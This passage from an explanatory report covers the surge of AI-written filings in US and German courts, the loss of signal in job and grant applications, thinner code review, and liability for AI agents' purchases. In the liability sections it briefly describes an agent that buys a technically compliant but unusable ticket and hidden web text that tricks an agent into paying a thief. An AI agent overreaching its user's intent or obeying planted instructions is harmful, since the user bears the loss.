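The strongest evidence comes from US federal courts. Shah and Levy examined about 4.6 million non-prisoner civil cases in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). Cases in which at least one side had no lawyer made up about 11% of the total for nearly two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. By May 2026, people without lawyers had filed another 29,323 that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

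Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil-rights and consumer-credit disputes, and hardly appeared in fields like patent law. One would expect this pattern if AI had made complaints easier to write.

Self-represented cases also produced more paperwork. In the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, court orders and so on) in their first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before ChatGPT. Total entries in these cases rose by 158% per court, because entries per case rose by 38% and the number of cases rose by about 87% (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). Entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, so people without lawyers are not the only source of the extra work.

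Courts can't easily expand to handle more cases. Only Congress can increase the number of federal judges, and Shah and Levy report that current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. Even so, courts resolved self-represented cases about as quickly as before the pandemic.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. They ran complaints through a commercial AI detector, which flagged one of 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. But the sample included complaints written by lawyers, so these results don't show how many self-represented people used AI.

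Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes, including rising household debt and a retreat by the federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of people who can't afford a lawyer. Debt seems a weak explanation, because people who fall behind on payments are more likely to be sued than to sue, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The agencies' retreat may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

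According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), self-represented cases rose by 62% between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, while cases with lawyers fell by 3%. A general increase in lawsuits therefore does not explain the change either.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before it. The increase equals about 35% of the later cases. But in two large categories of case, the share of freely written complaints with an AI-like style rose by only 13.9 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cases, but it suggests that either the style measure misses much of the AI use or other causes also brought people to court.

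### Urgent applications in German social courts

German social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Urgent applications to the court in Duisburg rose 53%, from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026). Many came from people without lawyers, and the court attributes much of the increase to AI. Its judges say the texts are often extremely long and sometimes cite judgments that do not exist. Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions of more than 4,000 pages to German social courts.

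New cases of all kinds in Duisburg rose by only 13.4%, so urgent applications can increase sharply while the total increases moderately. This may help explain why Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some German courts, while the increases for whole states are much smaller.

| Courts | Increase in new cases, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hesse | Almost 20% |
| Berlin | 15.6% |
| Brandenburg | About 9% |
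| North Rhine-Westphalia (claims only) | 9.3% |

The figures for Hesse come from Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026), and those for Berlin and Brandenburg from Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026). In North Rhine-Westphalia, the increase followed six years of decline. The courts there received 66,308 claims in 2025, compared with 89,384 in 2018 (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026). They have handled more claims before, though possibly with more staff.

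AI is only one likely cause. The Duisburg report also describes many disputes, most of them urgent, over assistants for children in nurseries after a regional authority changed how it approved the assistants. According to a Bundestag document, the federal government was asked about other branches of the courts and replied that it knew people used AI to write submissions but had no concrete evidence of a current increase.

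Duisburg also had fewer judges, down from 31.3 to 29.4 full-time posts, and new cases per judge rose from about 305 to 369. The backlog grew by 4.4%, but the average time to resolve an ordinary claim fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months.

### Fees, blocks and AI for officials

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Many responses were small or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. The table shows three kinds of response.

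| Response | Share of cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More friction, such as fees, caps and identity checks | 17% | Japan blocked consultation comments from certain internet addresses | It also stops people with genuine requests |
| Redesign of the service | 15% | South Korea added a way to check that case numbers are genuine | Larger changes can take years |
| AI tools for staff | 25% | UK planning authorities analyse the sentiment of many comments at once | The law often limits automated decisions |

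Governments could also make requests less rewarding, for instance by cutting benefits or fining people whose applications fail. That usually requires legislation and could conflict with other aims, such as reducing poverty.

The fastest response is to make requests harder or more expensive to submit, because an office can raise an existing fee or close an online form without rebuilding anything. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. taz (2026) reports that in November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee".

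A fee restores the old cost, but it excludes different people than the difficult form did. If the complaints office charged €55, a complaint would again cost a passenger €60 in total, and the number of complaints might return to about 400 a week. The form mainly deterred people who had little time or wrote poorly. A fee would mainly deter people with little money, though a claims company could pay it easily. In-person appointments would exclude others, such as people who live far away or can't leave work. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction tends to burden poorer people and those with weak digital skills most, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications.

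Some barriers to making requests also stop working as agents improve. For example, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs no longer reliably distinguish people from software. A verified digital identity would let an office limit how many complaints each person files, but it would not shorten the complaints.

Redesigning a procedure can reduce the number of requests without turning anyone away. mySociety runs a site that publishes the answers to information requests, so one person's answer can save others from asking. Publishing answers doesn't work for benefits, since one claimant's payment does not help the next. It also does little for planning disputes, where one side wins only if the other loses and both have reason to send more text. mySociety would rather change such procedures so that the number of comments is no longer treated as a sign of public opinion.

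AI tools can help staff sort and summarise requests, but they may also give senders less reason to be brief. If the complaints office uses AI to reduce every complaint to a paragraph, the traveller's agent loses little by sending forty pages instead of four. Someone still has to check that the summary includes the fact that decides the case.

Schmitz and colleagues do not consider flooding a severe operational risk so far. The strain has been moderate compared with earlier mass comment campaigns, and most of the responses seem to have worked, although the researchers didn't measure their effects. They expect friction to be enough to stop most future surges, and worry more that governments will rely on it because they have prepared nothing else.

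### Why a cap may lead to longer requests

Limiting the number of requests does not limit the work each one causes. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the example of two patent applications that a cap would count equally, one with three claims and ten pages, the other with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. This difference in workload matters more as the number of applications rises. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

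Naito defines an institution's load as

W = V × L,

where V is the number of submissions in a period and L is the staff time each one needs. The institution can keep up only while W is no greater than its capacity C. If V grows by a rate gᵥ each year and L by a rate gₗ, the load grows by a rate g, where

1 + g = (1 + gᵥ)(1 + gₗ).

If capacity stays constant and the load starts at W₀, the load reaches capacity after

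t = ln(C/W₀) / ln(1 + g) years.

Suppose the complaints office has 25% more capacity than it needs, the number of complaints grows by 20% a year, and the time each one takes grows by 5% a year. The total workload grows by 26% a year and reaches capacity after about one year. With double the staff, it would reach capacity after about four years. With complaints capped at the present number and no extra staff, it would take about four and a half years, because only the time per complaint would grow.

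The cap works well in this calculation because the calculation assumes that people's complaints stay the same. But if the traveller may file only one complaint a year, her agent has good reason to include every grievance and every possible legal argument, since adding pages takes almost no effort. If the time the office needs for each complaint then grew by 15% a year, it would reach its capacity in about a year and a half.

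Naito proposes scoring submissions by features that a program can count, such as pages and references, and limiting the total score that reviewers accept in each period. Anyone who wanted to submit more would have to wait. Simulations suggest this could give an institution about three more years than better supervision alone, but they rely on assumed growth rates. Counting pages could also penalise people whose cases need a lot of evidence, such as disabled claimants with long medical histories.

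### Claims that friction used to keep out

More requests can also mean that more people are getting what they are entitled to. Difficult forms put off people with valid claims too, and Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain such barriers because they reduce demand. The judges in Duisburg write that people use AI to overcome language barriers and a shortage of specialist lawyers. Germany has about 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to the Bundestag document.

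Many claims in the social courts succeed. In Duisburg, 33.4% of claims in 2025 ended in full or partial success. In Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the claims that the courts decided, down from 23.35% the year before, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Authorities there conceded another 1,403 claims without a judgment. A small fall in the success rate could mean that some of the new claims are weaker, but not that they are all worthless.

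US evidence is less encouraging about the chance of winning, as self-represented people win fewer than 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. Levy told MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was "sort of unclear" whether people were gaining greater access to justice in a substantive sense. But quick settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. More people probably got something from the other side, though the data do not show how much they got.

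Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to justice from "access to drafting", the ability to produce a complaint that a court will accept. Freely written complaints with an AI-like style contained more legal citations than others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. AI may supply citations without improving the case, or people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it. First-time plaintiffs filed 79.4% of the AI-like complaints and 70.2% of the others, so habitual litigants don't account for all of the surge. The poorest plaintiffs don't account for most of it either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

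Fewer people may need to file alone if they can afford a lawyer. In US social-security appeals, where fees are capped and representatives handle most claims, the share of self-represented plaintiffs fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. The German judges' association NRV (2026) suggests that courts could help people file online. On a guided form, an applicant could state which decision she is challenging and why the matter is urgent, so the judge doesn't have to search for this in a long generated text.

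Such help would make valid claims easier to handle, but governments would still have to pay them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many entitled people have claimed in the past. If agents help more entitled people claim, the department will need more money, even if every form is short and correct.

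## How applications, reviews and workplace output lose value

A complaints office that falls behind can catch up by hiring staff, because a complaint still contains the same facts when someone finally reads it. An employer with too many applications may also have a problem that extra staff can't solve. Suppose the traveller wants a new job, and her agent sends each of forty companies a careful letter about its work. Such a letter used to be evidence that the applicant was interested in the company, since few people would otherwise spend an evening writing it. It is much weaker evidence now that an agent can write it for her.

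### What a careful letter used to show

Economists call an action like this a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal reveals a hidden quality only if sending it is more difficult or expensive for people who lack that quality.

Imagine that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suited to it. A suited applicant knows the field and can write a careful letter in two hours. An unsuited one has to look everything up and needs eight. Both value their time at €20 an hour, so the letter costs them €40 and €160. The better chance of an interview is worth €100 to either. The 20 suited people therefore write careful letters, and the other 80 send a standard one. A letter separates the two groups as long as

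c₁ < B < c₂,

where c₁ is its cost to a suited applicant, c₂ its cost to an unsuited one, and B the value of the better chance it brings.

Then agents cut the cost of a careful letter to €1 for everyone. All 100 applicants send one, and the chance that a careful letter comes from a suited person falls from 100% to 20%, the same as for an applicant picked at random. Careful letters no longer give anyone an advantage, but everyone has to keep sending them because an applicant who sent a standard letter would now stand out.

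Cover letters also used to show interest in the job, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. Someone who would probably turn down an offer had little reason to spend two hours writing a letter, but may well pay €1 for one.

In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make differences in applicants' skill harder or easier to see, depending on the conditions. Employers could learn more from application letters than before if suited applicants got much better letters out of their agents than unsuited applicants did.

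### Evidence from Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data covered about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they responded to the details of the job. A proposal lost its points for tailoring if it nearly copied one the freelancer had already sent. Click records showed how long each freelancer spent on an application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

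| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that improved the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Higher score predicted a finished job with a five-star rating | Yes | No |

In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI writing tool, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average. Proposals that freelancers spent more time on tended to score lower when written with the tool, whereas before ChatGPT they had tended to score higher. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a standard one, but they could no longer use the difference to predict who would do good work. The time a freelancer spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star job, but employers can't see how long a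 proposal took.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how hiring changes when employers can no longer judge freelancers' ability from written applications. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the information that written applications gave employers. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. With less information about ability, employers gave more weight to price, and the most able freelancers tended to have higher costs and could not match the lowest bids. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained slightly, because lower prices more than made up for weaker workers.

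Nobody has observed these changes in hiring directly. The simulation removes the signal completely, but real employers still gave proposals some weight. Its estimates of ability also come from freelancers' prices and the time they spent on applications, so they could be too low for a good programmer who hated writing proposals.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also used data from Freelancer.com in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They agree that cover letters have become less informative, but found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages had changed. The hiring results are compatible, since employers can fill as many jobs as before with different people, and the simulation predicted only a 1.5% fall in hiring. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Cui and colleagues expect more harm in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals, but even on Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert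 estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Recruiters may also ignore some of the added polish. In two field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. Interview invitations did not rise, because the models mainly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters.

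The old signal was arguably unfair. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* points out that people who could afford it have long paid for help with their writing, and that AI now offers similar help to nearly everyone. This is a good reason not to miss letters that mainly rewarded fluent English. But employers on Freelancer.com seem to have valued letters tailored to the job, while general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone had no statistically significant effect on whom they hired.

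### Grant proposals and peer review

Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, and those for Marie Curie fellowships by 142%, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). If its budget doesn't change, a scheme that used to fund one proposal in five can fund only about one in eight after a 57% rise. Researchers then have reason to send more proposals, which lowers the odds again. Part of the rise may have causes other than AI, such as cuts elsewhere that push researchers to apply more widely.

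Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London who analysed these data with James Wilsdon, worries about the content of proposals as well as their number. He describes a "quality compression" in which "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same", according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). If every proposal is well organised and well written, reviewers find it harder to tell an excellent idea from an acceptable one.

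The ideas in grant proposals may also be getting more alike. A study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. It linked the use of language models to less original proposals that often resembled earlier projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Researchers without a new idea may rely more on a model, which could explain part of the link.

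There is less evidence on conference peer review. Schneier on Security reports that AI conferences are flooded with generated papers and that academic reviewers increasingly use AI to assess submissions, but gives no figures for either. When reviewers use AI this way, a review may no longer show that someone who knows the subject has read the paper. If three reviewers paste a paper into the same model, their reviews may give the conference little more than one opinion.

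### Open-source projects

Outsiders usually propose changes to open-source software by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers can inspect before they merge it into the code. A contributor once had to understand at least part of the project to write one, so a working pull request was some evidence that its author could explain and repair it later. An agent can now write one for someone who has never read the code.

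Maintainers don't seem to respond by checking these contributions more closely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true for changes written without AI. The AI-assisted changes may have been easier, which would justify a lighter check.

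*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed 224 organisations that work on AI. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of their pull requests showed traceable use of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The typical review rate for those with traceable AI use was about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

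Comments fell much more. By June 2026, pull requests that used AI drew comments at 36% of the early 2024 rate, and those with no visible AI use at 46%. Since comments fell almost as steeply in the second group, reviewers are probably not just skipping AI-generated code. They may have less time for every change, or some changes in the second group may contain AI-written code that nobody could trace.

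### When a colleague's agent makes the work

An agent can save the person it works for an hour but create half an hour of extra work for a colleague. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

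| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, though AI probably does not account for all of the increase. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month, they linked AI use to an increase of about 1.5 times, and some other methods gave smaller effects. The extra work was apparently real, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the company added proportionally more features and bug fixes.

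Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The person who submitted the code can't tell whether such an approval came from a careful reader who found nothing wrong or from someone who barely looked.

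None of this proves that the software got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but a company can wait longer for each change and still finish more of them. It may well be getting more sound work from its staff and money than before. But these quality measures catch only quick, visible failures, and would miss code that works today but that nobody understands in two years.

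In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits, the small batches in which programmers save their work, rose by 180% with all generations of tools combined, while projects rose by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%. The release figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

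Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production, and with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, output Y depends on code X and human work H as

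Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while people work as before raises Y to 1.21. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

The same study found more new apps in four online marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data cannot show which, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves. Together, the two studies support the claim that AI moves the bottleneck from writing to checking and finishing, but they do not show that overall output has declined.

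A company can respond more easily than a funder or an employer, because it controls both the writers and the reviewers. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people on the later stages. Demirer and his colleagues recommend setting targets for the depth of review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

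### Which remedies bring the information back

Rees told Times Higher Education that AI detectors produce "a huge number of false positives" and that bans on AI are unenforceable. Even a perfect detector would identify only who had used AI, and the employer would still need to find out who is suited to the job. It could still restore part of the signal that applications give employers. When recruiters in *Labor market signals* learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

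A fee reduces the number of applications, but it raises the share of suited applicants only if the receiver can later tell them from unsuited ones. Suppose a job is worth €2,000 to whoever gets it and the employer interviews well. A suited applicant with a 1 in 10 chance expects to gain €200, and an unsuited one with a 1 in 200 chance expects to gain €10, so a €50 fee deters only the unsuited applicant. If the employer can't tell them apart, both have the same chance and the fee deters them equally, though it deters people with little money more. A deposit returned to everyone who passes a basic check is fairer to honest applicants, but it also works only if the check can tell applicants apart.

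Some funders might prefer a lottery among all proposals above a quality threshold. This spares reviewers the work of ranking proposals they can't reliably distinguish and removes the reward for polishing a proposal that already passes, but it doesn't restore lost information about which proposals are better. If AI helps nearly every proposal pass the threshold, the funder would be choosing almost at random. Researchers could also submit more proposals to improve their chances, unless the funder limits how many each may submit.

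Interviews and trial work restore the lost information, because the applicant has to show the skill itself. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that AI cannot game, or short trial hires that let employers see how well someone works. These take a lot of staff time. Interviewing 100 applicants for half an hour each would take one person more than a week. Candidates can also use AI to cheat in remote interviews. Rees would give more weight to a researcher's track record, adjusted for career stage. Past work is harder to fake than a proposal, but newcomers have little of it. On Freelancer.com, about a fifth of the applications after ChatGPT's release came from people who had never been hired there.

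Employers and funders can also let AI do the first reading. This saves time, but a screener that gives high scores to well-tailored text favours what agents can easily produce. If an employer had ranked proposals by the score in Galdin and Silbert's study, those written with the platform's writing tool would have moved towards the top, although a high score no longer predicted good work. Applicants' agents can also test drafts on a similar model before sending one, and the employer may then adjust the screener. Rees expects that if agents both write and review grant proposals, the system will end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded".

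Schneier on Security calls this an arms race that the screeners will never permanently win, but still recommends AI tools to help institutions cope with the volume. Screening may work better for facts that neither side gains by distorting. Galdin and Silbert point out that language models can improve communication when the sender wants to inform rather than persuade, for instance when an applicant describes the kinds of job she wants. If the traveller can't work nights, she gains nothing by having her agent hide this from an employer who needs night staff, since she would turn the job down anyway.

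## Who bears the loss when an agent errs

Suppose a traveller who lives in the United States tells her agent to buy the cheapest ticket that arrives by Friday evening, for no more than $350. The agent buys one for $300 with her card. It meets every condition she set, but it leaves her an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bag, so she will almost certainly miss the second flight. The airline refuses a refund, and she still needs to get to her destination while her refund claim drags on.

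Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, uses a similar ticket to show how such disputes arise. The traveller can argue that she didn't need to say the ticket had to be usable. The provider can answer that its agent followed her instructions.

Another Mondaq article calls such purchases "misauthorized". She delegated something to a genuine agent, but the result is not what she meant to allow. This differs from a thief using her card, where nobody would claim that she had agreed to the purchase, and from choosing the flight herself and regretting it, where the loss would be hers. The parties will often disagree about which of the three descriptions fits, because the answer affects who pays.

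### What each side would have to prove

She can try to recover the $300 from three parties.

| Claim against | Who must prove what | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her bank, which issued the card | The bank must prove that the agent had authority to use the card | She gave the agent her card |
| The airline | She must prove that it misled the agent or did not supply what the agent ordered | It supplied exactly that ticket |
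| The agent's provider | She must prove that it broke its contract with her or was careless, and that this caused her loss | Her settings allowed the purchase |

The claim against the provider is the least predictable. No US payment rule covers it, so a court would have to examine what she told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The provider probably holds the log of the agent's steps, while the airline and the bank have only records of the order and the payment. If the log shows that the agent identified the short connection and bought the ticket anyway, her case becomes much stronger, but she may have trouble getting the log.

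A provider that pays her may have a claim against the company that trained the model. The provider would have to prove that the model caused the error, rather than the provider's own software or the traveller's vague request.

### Debit cards, credit cards and business payments

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. Its definition of an unauthorised transfer, quoted in Bankers' Compliance Consulting's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave her card or password, until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, she is "fully liable" if, for example, a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave. This is harsher than Mondaq's description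 of the rule, in which a transfer is "presumed authorized" once the consumer has handed over her credentials. She could rebut a presumption by showing that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

The fact that a program is not a person probably does not help the user. If the agent is her tool, as an appeals court said of Perplexity's assistant in a different area of law, she made the transfer herself. If the relevant person is the company behind the agent, she gave that company her card details.

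A transfer counts as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or password from the account holder through fraud or robbery. It is less clear whether a payment counts as unauthorised when hidden text on a website tricks the account holder's agent into paying a thief, because the thief never had the card or password.

Regulation Z, the credit-card rule, leads to much the same result. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, which means use that brings her no benefit, by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". According to Mondaq, this standard "arguably" makes her responsible for an agent that exceeds its authority. The commentary in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* is clearer. A cardholder who gives someone her card and permission to use it is liable when that person exceeds the permission, unless she has already told the issuer to stop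 accepting that person's use of the card.

She has more protection if she never gave the agent her card. If it found the number in an old email and, without any authority, placed an internet order using the card details alone, the issuer can't charge her even the $50.

If she paid by credit card, she can also raise her claims against the airline with the card issuer and withhold the disputed amount. She must first try to settle with the airline, and the purchase must exceed $50. It must also usually have taken place in her state or within 100 miles of her address, and state law determines where an online purchase takes place. But she can raise only claims she already has against the airline, and she may have none if the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered and described it accurately.

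Businesses' payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in nearly identical form. Under Massachusetts's *Section 4A-202*, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. An order that passes the check binds the customer "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves it followed it in good faith. To decide whether a procedure was reasonable, a court considers the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar customers use.

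The bank must also follow the customer's written restrictions if they arrive in time and do not conflict with an earlier agreement. The consumer rules mention only a notice that ends someone's authority. The table compares the likely results when an agent pays more than its principal allowed.

| What the customer had told the bank | Consumer's debit or credit card | Business payment order |
|---|---|---|
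| Nothing | The consumer pays | The business pays, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |
| "Refuse this agent's payments above $200" | The consumer probably pays, unless the bank had agreed to enforce the limit | The bank probably pays |
| "Stop accepting this agent's payments" | The bank pays most or all of it | The bank probably pays |

A business can therefore shift some of the risk of overreach to its bank by putting a limit in writing. A consumer who gives her agent the same limit has less protection, even though she is less likely to know the rule.

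### How contracts shift the risk

Merchants can write their own terms about who authorised a purchase. In March 2026, Target changed its terms to cover a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. If a customer lets the assistant act for her, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you" (Thubron, *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*). Target does not guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", according to ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms. The terms also require the customer to review what the agent does and promptly report anything she considers unauthorised (ConductAtlas, separate record).

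These terms may cost customers less than they appear to, because Target still accepts returns under its usual policy. Someone whose agent buys the wrong lamp can return it without proving that the purchase was unauthorized. A similar clause would matter more for airlines and hotels, which often sell nonrefundable tickets and rooms.

Banks can restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards in their terms. Aaron Painter, the head of an identity-verification company, says in Kiplinger that even without such terms, banks tend to hold the customer responsible for an agent's purchase. Painter has a commercial interest in warning people about this, but the payment rules mostly support his claim.

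Providers also try to pass the risk on to their customers. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large, unnamed provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. Such a clause allocates losses between the provider and its customer, but it can't take away the rights of a third party who never agreed to it.

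The card networks impose some duties on providers in return for access. According to Mondaq, Visa requires them to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep detailed records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still sue it. Mastercard tells developers that its ordinary dispute and chargeback processes apply to purchases by agents. In a chargeback, the card issuer reverses a payment, usually at the merchant's expense.

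On 14 April 2026, American Express announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. Regulation Z would probably treat this booking as authorised, but the new protection is meant to cover such errors.

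The protection applies only if the agent is registered and sends American Express a verified record of what the customer wanted. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as still to come, while Kiplinger calls the company the only card provider that offers it. American Express can take this risk fairly cheaply for now because few people let agents buy things for them.

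### What Moffatt v. Air Canada settles

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI involved a chatbot that gave information but made no purchases. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. It called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*.

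The 2024 decision gives customers a good argument when a company tries to deny responsibility for information its software gave them. It doesn't bind courts in other countries, but Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. The same reasoning would probably work against the traveller if she told the airline that her agent, not she, had bought the ticket.

The tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from the company that built the chatbot. It also had no reason to consider software that exceeds its user's instructions, since Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer such questions. The decision is therefore of little help in assessing the traveller's claim against her agent's provider.

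### Law in force in late 2026

The United States has no federal statute specifically on liability for AI agents, so people seeking compensation from a provider mostly rely on contract, negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, the traveller would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Legal experts at a panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panel* said that product liability could also apply if an AI system counts as a product and is defective or lacks proper warnings.

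In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. The ruling shows that a judge may accept AI as a product, but it does not establish that the claims were justified. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses outside contract law, so product liability is less useful when an agent buys a bad ticket than when it injures someone.

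The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 has a similar limit, because it does not cover financial loss alone. It lets consumers claim against manufacturers, without proving fault, for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data caused by defective products, and it expressly includes software. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive could help someone whose agent deletes her family photographs, if the agent was defective, but it would not help the traveller recover her $300.

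### Bills in Congress

On 1 October 2026, following incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents. A company or person who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack.

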